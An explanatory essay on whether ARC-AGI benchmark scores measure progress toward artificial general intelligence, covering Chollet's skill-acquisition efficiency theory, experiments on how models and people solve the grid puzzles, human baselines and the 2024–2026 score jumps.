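# Whether ARC-AGI scores track progress toward artificial general intelligence

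## What ARC-AGI tests and the theory of intelligence behind it

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. The French software engineer François Chollet introduced the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted to test how efficiently a system learns something new, because most AI tests reward existing knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he later co-founded, maintains the tests, verifies scores and runs a yearly competition. In its paper on the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It treats the scores as a measure of how far AI still is from that. Critics say the scores measure skill at one peculiar kind of puzzle.

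### A puzzle, and three versions of the test

A puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI consists of colored grids no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker usually sees two to five example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid, and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, describes a puzzle that is easy to put into words. A small version goes like this.

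In the first pair, the input is a black grid with three pink cells in an L, made up of one cell and its neighbors to the right and below. The output adds a yellow cell in the notch of the L. In the second pair, the input has two pink Ls turned different ways, and the output adds a yellow cell in each notch. The rule is to copy the grid and add a yellow cell wherever one would complete an L into a two-by-two square. The test-taker must then produce the output for a new input, which has a single L in the bottom right corner with the missing cell up and to the left. The correct answer keeps the three pink cells and puts yellow in that gap, and an answer with even one wrong cell earns no credit.

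ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of static puzzles of this sort. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the colored objects and fit each one into the hole that matches its shape. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces static grids with short games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both what the moves do and what counts as winning.

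Arguments about what ARC-AGI scores show about AGI are mostly about validity, the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. In a driving test, for example, the examiner watches a learner on a few local streets, and people treat a pass as evidence that the learner can drive safely on other roads. That inference is reasonably sound if the learner has practiced all over town. It is much weaker if an instructor has drilled the learner on the examiner's usual route, even if nobody cheated and the learner drove well during the test.

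### Why skill alone is poor evidence

Hackett recalls that in 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human intellect. Engineers have since built programs that beat every human player but can only play chess.

Chollet explains the disappointment by arguing that, with enough knowledge or data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with a system that hardly generalizes. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the builders of chess engines did, or supply training data in bulk. OpenAI took the second route with OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2 that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. So Chollet proposes to measure how much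 new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency.

### The formula

The formal version uses algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A long string of alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long string of coin flips has high complexity. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input, so it is small when y already contains most of the information needed to produce x.

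In plain notation, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is:

> I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ over curricula C of { Pr(C) · GD(T,C) / ( P(T) + E(T,C) ) } ]

The symbols have the following meanings. "Solution" stands for the shortest program that reaches the required skill at a task.

- The scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about. A system has no intelligence score apart from some scope.
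- θ(T) is the level of skill required at task T, and ω(T) is a weight for how much that task matters and for putting different skill scales on a common footing.
- C is a curriculum, meaning the whole sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, and Pr(C) is the probability of each.
- GD(T,C) is generalization difficulty: H(solution | best training solution, initial system) / H(solution). The "best training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If it already works on the test, the ratio is near 0. If the test calls for something quite different, the ratio is near 1.
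- P(T) stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training: [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] / H(solution).
- E(T,C) stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, again as a share of H(solution). Repeated and irrelevant data add nothing.

The formula is roughly skill times generalization, divided by the sum of priors and experience. A second version replaces the fixed skill level with the highest skill the system can reach.

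Suppose two programs learn the same card game and end up playing equally well. Both start with a tenth of the solution built in. System A gets another three tenths from its training games and has to generalize to cover the remaining six tenths. System B plays so many games that it gets eight tenths from them and has to generalize to cover only one tenth. With a single curriculum each and the weights set to 1, A scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and B scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. By the formula, A is more than thirteen times as intelligent as B, although they play equally well. B scores lower because its extra training data both increased the denominator and reduced the amount of generalizing left to do.

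### From the formula to a score

Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because no program can compute H in general. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function even approximates H to within a fixed error. The number also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes H by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but generalization difficulty is a ratio, so the constant can matter. Gurevich takes a task whose numerator is 1 and whose denominator is 100, a difficulty of 0.01. In a second language both quantities are larger by a million, so the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or nearly 1, at the other end of the scale. Gurevich accepts in principle that one could fix a language with as little built-in information as possible, though H would remain uncomputable.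 He thinks the mathematics serves as inspiration and that Chollet's approach does not really depend on it.

An ARC-AGI-1 score is a much simpler measure, the share of puzzles that a system solves. It doesn't account for priors or experience, so System A and System B would get the same score.

The design of the puzzles is supposed to make up for this. If every test-taker brings the same built-in knowledge and sees the same few examples, the formula's denominator is the same for all of them, and whoever solves more puzzles has learned more efficiently. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, explicitly treats the example pairs as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

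Chollet restricts the puzzles to core knowledge to equalize priors. The term comes from developmental psychology, where Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that people have a few basic systems of understanding from birth or very early childhood. His list covers objects that persist and touch one another, agents that pursue goals, counting and simple arithmetic, and elementary geometry. To solve the L puzzle, a person or machine must see three touching cells as one object and know what a square is, but doesn't need words. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's public account of its tests, says they leave out language because English would disadvantage people who don't speak it and machines that weren't trained on large amounts of text.

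Experience is harder to equalize. Chollet made every puzzle different and kept some of them hidden. He also asked for developer-aware generalization, his term for handling puzzles that are new to both the system and its developers. If developers knew the puzzles, they could work out the answers in advance and build them into the system as priors.

Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of similar puzzles. The model's experience then includes everything in those puzzles that bears on the new one, as well as the three example pairs. It has less left to generalize, which puts it in the position of System B, and its score rises. The score still accurately measures puzzle-solving skill, but it no longer measures efficiency. Such training is also easy to set up. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on its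 own successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, by accident or design.

Hackett thinks no choice of puzzles can stop developers from anticipating a test. They need some description of the test before they can sensibly build anything for it, and any description detailed enough for that also lets them guess what the puzzles will be like. A language model has also absorbed a great deal about visual puzzles and IQ tests from its training text, so its developers can exploit knowledge they never consciously had. Hackett seems right that no test can be guaranteed to be unpredictable, but some tests are harder to anticipate than others, and the foundation has been trying to make its own harder to anticipate.

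The early leaderboards did not correct for any of this either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems of similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. Cost is different from experience, and Chollet left computing effort out of his formula, so the finding does not show that one system learned from less data than another. It does show that a percentage score alone can leave out large differences between systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 competition, said that ARC-AGI-3 would allow a formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency "for the first time", which implies that the first two versions had not.

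### The weaknesses Chollet listed

Chollet listed ARC's weaknesses in the original 2019 paper, including that "Test validity is not established." By validity he meant how well performance on the test predicts performance at other things. He proposed large statistical studies on people, like those psychologists run for IQ tests, and later studies of whether AI systems that solve ARC are also useful across a range of real tasks. He suggested that a program with human-level ARC performance might learn many human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he called such claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the old hopes that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

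The other weaknesses Chollet listed are more technical. He had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle demands. The scoring was all or nothing, and a solver could not test hypotheses by asking for new examples. He was unsure whether the puzzles captured core knowledge correctly, or whether psychologists had the right list of what core knowledge includes. With only 1,000 puzzles, some overlapping in concept, there might be shortcuts that needed no intelligence.

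The worry about shortcuts soon proved correct. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries in the first public competition, in 2020, together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force program search, which tries enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples.

There is less evidence on validity. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 and found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or self-reported aptitude for puzzles. They take this as a sign that the puzzles measure general problem-solving ability. The result is decent evidence that specialists have no advantage, but weak evidence of validity in Chollet's 2019 sense, because a test whose scores predicted nothing else could produce the same result. Stronger evidence would be a correlation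 between scores and an independent measure of how well people learn new things.

ARC Prize's public claims have meanwhile become much stronger. The foundation now describes ARC-AGI as the only AI benchmark "that measures our progress towards general intelligence".

### The inference from score to AGI

To get from a higher score to progress toward AGI, one has to accept four claims:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for AGI, is skill-acquisition efficiency.
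2. Grid puzzles and small games are a fair sample of the tasks over which that efficiency counts.
3. Priors and experience are under enough control that a higher score reflects more efficient learning.
4. Systems that improve on the test also improve at learning other things.

Experiments and scores can provide evidence for or against the last three claims, which are empirical, but the definition has to be judged by argument, and many critics have disputed it.

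Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn faster than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. That clashes with ordinary usage, and the formula doesn't avoid the result, because an adult's relevant knowledge counts as priors, which go in the denominator. The best answer is the distinction psychologists draw between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. ARC-AGI is about only the fluid kind. An adult can have less of it than a teenager and still give better advice. This answer means that the definition covers only part of what people usually mean by "intelligence".

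Chen also objects that machines would outrank humans under Chollet's definition because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. This gets the definition backwards, since it ignores speed and gives a lower score for every informative data point used. Chen's objection about learning curves is stronger. One student may reach 90% mastery quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first. Under Chollet's formula, which student is the more efficient learner depends on the skill level θ that the evaluator picks, so two evaluators could rank the same two systems in opposite orders without either making a mistake. This makes it harder to compare systems with a single number, but it hardly invalidates the formula, since whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is faster also depends on the distance chosen.

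Some researchers would separate intelligence from learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) imagines a language model with frozen parameters that reliably gives correct answers in some domain. It argues that the model is intelligent within that domain even though it cannot learn, and that Chollet's efficiency is a separate dimension. Chollet would call the model's ability a skill, produced by whatever process built the model. The disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" means. It is also less relevant to ARC than it looks, because a model with frozen parameters can still infer a new rule from the examples it is given, and a grid puzzle requires only that kind of learning.

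Humans may look like efficient learners only because hundreds of millions of years of natural selection trained them in advance. If so, comparing a person's handful of examples with a model's training data is unfair to the model. Chollet replies that evolution passes on information at a very low rate, so people are born with limited knowledge. He argues that whatever they do inherit should be written down and allowed for both people and models, which is the purpose of the core knowledge list. The strength of this reply depends on how complete the list is, which Chollet himself counted among the weaknesses.

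Hackett makes a more fundamental objection, that the definition of intelligence behind ARC-AGI ignores whether a system has goals of its own. Hackett argues that an intelligent creature has such goals and changes its behavior to keep pursuing them when conditions change. A system that acquires skills its developers chose is, in Hackett's view, more like a well-bred dog, whose breeder supplied the intelligence. Hackett is right about the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also finds that it does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. But a machine that could learn any human job as fast as a person, and did so only when asked, would still transform the economy, and most people would call it AGI even if it had no goals of its own.

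Gurevich's criticism is milder. He agrees that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Gurevich also put the question to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one for building systems with human-like abilities, not as the one true definition, and he openly takes the range of human tasks as its scope. Chen is right that this is too human-centered for a universal definition, but the foundation already defines AGI by comparison with humans.

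The first claim in the inference is true more or less by definition, and other people define AGI differently. "The problem is that we don't know what we want," the machine learning engineer Arseny Moskvichev said of AGI in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. One common definition is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize rejects this as a measure of intelligence because such a system might owe its skills to extensive training. That is a good reason not to call the system intelligent in Chollet's sense, but an employer or a finance ministry would have little reason to care how it got its skills. If AGI means automation, a rising ARC-AGI score shows progress only if the systems that get better at the puzzles also get better at the work.

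## Controlled experiments on how people and models solve the puzzles

A solver can get a puzzle right without grasping the idea behind it. In the L puzzle, the intended rule is to complete each L into a square, but "color yellow any black cell with pink cells on two of its sides" gives the same answer without involving squares. This second rule would fail on a test grid with a single black cell between two Ls, because it would color that cell too. One correct grid therefore isn't enough to tell which rule the solver used. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her group have done much of the experimental work on this problem.

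### Puzzles grouped by concept

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested the program that came second in the 2020 ARC competition. It had solved one puzzle that required identifying the color of the topmost stripe and another that required moving every object to a red boundary. They wrote new puzzles based on the same two ideas, and the program solved 29% of the "top and bottom" variations and 8% of the "boundary" ones.

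Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) turned this method into a full test in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten handmade puzzles with three test grids each, or 480 test grids in all. They deliberately made the puzzles easier than those in ARC-AGI-1.

The puzzles within a group vary. In the group about sameness, one puzzle asks the solver to keep only the objects that have the same shape, and another asks for the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a gray line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only the left half if they don't. A routine that compares shapes cell by cell might solve the first puzzle but would fail on the second. A shortcut may exist for any one puzzle, but it is unlikely to work across the group, so a solver that gets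 most of the group right probably has a general notion of sameness.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) gives overall scores of 91% for people, 52% for the winning program from the 2020 competition and 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4. On the "same and different" group, people averaged 88%, the program got 53% and GPT-4 got 17%, with three guesses allowed per grid. People who answered incorrectly had often understood the idea. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of 482 participants for failing very simple puzzles or writing nonsense explanations, so the human scores describe people who were trying.

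### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

By 2025, the best models had improved on the 2023 machine scores and matched people on ConceptARC, at least when they read the puzzles as text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, tested whether the models were using the intended ideas. The researchers gave the 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for its answer grid and a rule in plain words. The models received the puzzles either as text, with a digit for each color, or as images. Some runs also let the model write and run Python code. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures and wrote down their rule after a correct answer.

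Percentage of grids correct on the first attempt, with medium reasoning effort for the models:

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

The human figure is 73% here and 91% in the earlier paper mainly because this one counts only the first guess.

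The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes: intended, unintended (the rule fits the examples but misses the idea) and incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples). In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each color, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example, but the numbers are arbitrary labels that people never saw. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding box.

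When the models received the puzzles as text and could use Python, about 27% of correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many of the rules were missing or unclear, but the true gap between people and o3 could be smaller than 20 percentage points.

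The unintended rules were also less reliable. The study's percentages imply that o3 produced the correct grid in about 96% of the cases where it stated the intended rule, but in only about 55% of those where it stated an unintended one. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Harder puzzles may lead to both unintended rules and wrong answers, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, many of the unintended rules fitted all the examples and then failed on the next grid, which is the kind of failure ConceptARC was built to detect.

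With images, accuracy instead understated how often models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the grids but solved only 29%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%, and Claude stated it for 14.4% and solved 6.9%. Models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. A score that counts only perfect grids treats these mistakes the same as a complete failure to understand the puzzle.

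Accuracy can also understate how well a model understands puzzles given as text. Counting correct grids in the wrong format raises Claude's text score from 60% to 72.5%. The size of the answer also affects accuracy. With text and Python, o3 beat people on "count" puzzles (80% against 61%), where the answer is often a single short row. It did far worse than people on "clean up" puzzles (47% against 89%), which require reproducing nearly the whole grid. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas argues that o3's sudden jump on ARC may overstate its gain in reasoning, because it was the first model able to handle grids of the length ARC happens to use.

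Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid a model produced followed from the rule it stated, and found that it did in over 90% of cases. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model could also have written a matching rule after the fact. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, but the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed. The shares are therefore stronger evidence than any single odd rule.

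Mitchell concludes from work like this that accuracy on a test is not enough to show that a model has the ability the test was designed to measure. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on Mitchell's blog, gives three reasons a high score can mislead: the test questions may have been in the training data, the model may piece together an answer from similar questions, or it may exploit an accidental pattern. The image results show that a low score can also mislead.

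### Newer models

These results are for models from 2025. Beger and colleagues did not run the stated-rule test on newer models, and apparently no one has published a repeat on the models of 2026. Several related experiments suggest that the problem persists.

In a preliminary test on OpenAI's later GPT-5.2, the same group replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The group attributes the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual digit format. A less damning possibility is that unfamiliar symbols are harder for a language model to process.

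*PotARCin* tested whether five models from 2026 could use a puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether other input-output pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a spoiled one, and work backward from an output to an input. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the models got 63–89% of ordinary grids right but passed all five tests on 21–58% of puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1–8% of the puzzles.

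Part of this drop would occur even if failures on the five tests were unrelated. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on each test, and multiplying those scores gives only 34%, which is lower than its actual combined score of 47%. A wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, so it is unsurprising that, as *PotARCin* stresses, models that have written a correct program seldom give wrong answers elsewhere that agree with it. The frequency of such contradictions is more informative. The paper's counts imply that when GPT-5.4 had written a program that passed the puzzle's own examples and test, it invented a wrong pair that contradicted the program about 12% of the time, a real but modest inconsistency. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody has measured how people do on the five tests.

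Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, returned to the original method with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. They tested models whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of puzzles but all ten for only 23%, so a test with a single grid per puzzle could make this model look much more reliable than it is. But careless slips also lower the all-ten score. A solver that knew every rule but slipped on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The study has no human results for comparison, and Qwen3.5-27B is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

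Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity on different puzzles. They tested whether the activity was more similar for two puzzles that had something in common than for two that did not. By chance, this would be true half the time. It was true 73% of the time for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, and 65% of the time for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. The model seems to represent something more general than individual puzzles, but its categories only partly match the ones the designers had in mind. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers have not shown that the model uses these categories to produce its answers.

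### How well people do

Claims that a model has reached "human level" on ARC-AGI depend on which human figure one uses. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 1,729 online workers on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Most workers got five puzzles, with three attempts at each, and about ten people tried any given puzzle. The average success rate was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set. With two attempts, which is what ARC Prize allows models, the evaluation average was 60.2%. Many people dropped out, so the researchers put the three-attempt evaluation average between 55.9% and 68.9%.

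For 790 of the 800 puzzles, or 98.8%, at least one person found the solution. The 98.8% figure shows that the puzzles are solvable, but it isn't a typical person's score, and it could be this high even if individuals scored quite poorly. If ten people each have a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. Some individuals do score close to 98.8%. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

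The same distinction applies to ARC-AGI-2. At least two people solved every puzzle in its evaluation sets, partly because the foundation removed candidates that fewer than two people had solved. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. The 407 participants succeeded on 62% of their attempts across all the candidate grids. For the final puzzles, Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 66% on individual grids, or 75% when they aggregate by puzzle. Both figures are probably slightly too high, since they come from the same sessions the foundation used to choose which puzzles to keep.

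Differences in pay might partly explain why people did about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on the easier ARC-AGI-1. The foundation paid its ARC-AGI-2 volunteers $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct puzzle, while the online workers who took ARC-AGI-1 got $10 and a possible $1 bonus. LeGris and colleagues say their average describes what paid internet workers typically do at that rate, not human ability as such.

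The human solving times in *ARC-AGI-3* differ from those in earlier studies. It gives averages of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. The original ARC-AGI-2 paper reports an average of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2, and the online workers took more than four minutes per attempt even on the ARC-AGI-1 training set.

### Whether a solver has to think like a person

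One objection is that these findings matter little, because a machine needn't reason as people do to be intelligent. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They don't call the unintended rules wrong, and they accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. They also concede that people might take the same shortcuts if they saw digits instead of pictures, which nobody has tested.

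The objection works against any argument that a model lacks intelligence merely because its rules mention cells and rows where a person would mention objects, since Chollet measures intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, which doesn't depend on how a system represents a rule. The objection doesn't support the stronger claim that a high score shows human-like abstraction, because that claim is about how the system reasons. It also doesn't apply to a rule that fits three examples but fails on the next grid, because the model has then failed to generalize by any standard.

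## Scores on the static puzzles and the objection that they are a narrow domain

A solver that always finds the intended rule might still be good only at colored grids, as chess programs are good only at chess. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this objection. Pfister and Jud both work at Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

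Pfister and Jud observe that the core knowledge behind the puzzles fits into a short list of grid operations, such as finding, recoloring, rotating and counting objects, and that every rule is some combination of these. A solver therefore never has to work out how to describe the puzzle, which they think is often the harder part of solving a problem. Someone planning a journey, for example, must decide what matters, such as price or travel time, before comparing routes.

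A solver can also check whether a candidate rule reproduces the example outputs, so it can try an enormous number of rules and submit one that fits. Outside puzzles and mathematics this is often impossible. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who tries out a bad idea may crash. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to build the simulation. If Pfister and Jud are right, a system could raise its score from 0% to 100% just by searching through grid operations more effectively, without getting any closer to AGI.

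### The jump in 2024

Early scores give ARC Prize a good reply to the objection that the puzzles are a narrow domain. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Language models improved at many other tasks in those four years, so training bigger models on more text was not enough to produce whatever ability the puzzles measured.

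In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, one of the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. People had solved puzzles for ARC Prize for roughly $5 each.

Something other than better reasoning may explain part of the jump. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training. Another possible cause, raised by anokas, is that o3 was the first model able to handle grids of the usual length.

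The low scores before 2024 pose another problem for ARC Prize. Pfister and Jud give the 2020 competition winner's score as 21%. Ranking systems by ARC-AGI-1 score in mid-2024 would have placed that program, which could only solve grid puzzles, well above GPT-4o. The score is a poor way to compare such different kinds of system. It is more informative for comparing GPT-4o with o3, because both are general-purpose language models.

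Pfister and Jud attribute o3's score to massive trial and error with ready-made operations. This explanation fits the results only partly. o3's score rose by only 12 percentage points when it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of 6. But ARC Prize's counts imply that each attempt ran to about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so o3 could have done plenty of trial and error within a single attempt. Chollet also thought o3 was searching through possible solutions, but he made clear that he was speculating.

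### Whether the test predicted anything

In its launch text for ARC-AGI-3, which Elektrine reposted, the foundation says the earlier versions "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs". "Tracked" is fair, because the o3 result came months before AI systems won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and got a perfect score at that year's ICPC programming contest. ARC Prize (2025) attributes both results to reasoning systems.

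The claim that ARC Prize predicted o3's success is harder to support. In October 2024, two months before the o3 result, it published a post on beating the test by combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits the examples. Chollet later called o3 a form of this, but he listed two important differences from what he had meant. Its "programs" were plain-language reasoning that no computer could run and check, and it could not learn to write them without human examples. ARC Prize itself called the score "surprising". It seems to have foreseen that bigger language models would not be enough, and roughly what was missing, but it connected o3 to program synthesis only after the result.

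ARC Prize made one clear numerical forecast in the o3 announcement, that o3 might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the leading models scored under 5% in early 2025. The forecast was good, but it concerned the foundation's own next test, which is much easier to predict than the course of AI.

### From 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

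The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not last. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, the best verified score for a commercial model. The startup Poetiq did better by putting Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, where the model proposes a solution, software checks it against the example pairs, and the model revises it based on the errors. The loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle. Later that month, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

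The loop works because a solver can check a rule before submitting it, which is the feature Pfister and Jud object to. The ARC Prize foundation partly agrees with them. It wrote in 2025 that AI could reliably automate tasks when the underlying model knows the subject well and something can check the answers. But these conditions also hold for much of mathematics and programming, so the puzzles may represent a larger class of problems than Pfister and Jud allow. That class still excludes the coffee machine example.

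The yearly competition is separate from the commercial leaderboard. Its entries must run offline within fixed computing limits, so they cannot call a commercial model. The 2025 winner, the team NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%.

Very small programs have also done well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the foundation's 2025 paper award, improves its answer over repeated passes through one small network. CompressARC starts from random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents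 AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | large language model | 5% | – |
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | small | 44% | 7% |
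| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | no neural network | – | 13% |
| Model reported by Faisal | 76 million parameters | – | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | large language model | – | 38% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, a model that presumably cannot write a sentence scored close to the best commercial model of a year earlier. This is strong evidence that a good score does not require general ability.

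CompressARC is weaker evidence against Chollet's theory, because it learns each rule from a few examples, with no other training data. By his formula, that could make it a very efficient learner, depending on how much knowledge its designers built into the network's structure. But it has shown this efficiency only on grids. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to rediscover known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Such tests bear directly on whether methods that work on the puzzles also work elsewhere, but few other solvers have been tested this way.

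### Test-time training and synthetic puzzles

ARC Prize credits the top scores of both 2024 and 2025 to systems that adapt to each puzzle and practice on altered copies of it. In test-time training, the model's parameters change while it is taking the test. For the L puzzle, with its two example pairs, a typical system would work like this:

1. Software turns and mirrors the examples. A grid has eight orientations, so two pairs become sixteen. Swapping colors consistently across a whole puzzle gives many more.
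2. The model sees one pair and the input of the other, and predicts the missing output.
3. Software compares the prediction with the real output and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this many times.
4. The adjusted model solves the actual test grid in several orientations. Software turns the answers back and picks the one that comes up most consistently.
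5. Software restores the original parameters and moves on to the next puzzle.

Most of this is consistent with Chollet's theory, since the model learns from the examples that every test-taker gets. The altered copies are a partial exception, because they rely on the developers' knowledge that ARC rules usually still hold after a rotation or a change of colors, which a person would have to notice or assume.

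Synthetic puzzles are a bigger problem. A developer writes one short program that applies a rule, such as completing every L into a square, and another that draws random grids where the rule makes sense. Together they produce as many puzzles as the developer wants, with correct answers. A language model can then write more rules or combine old ones. ARC Prize describes NVARC's entry as driven by synthetic data, with test-time training added. NVIDIA, which employs both team members, says they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model.

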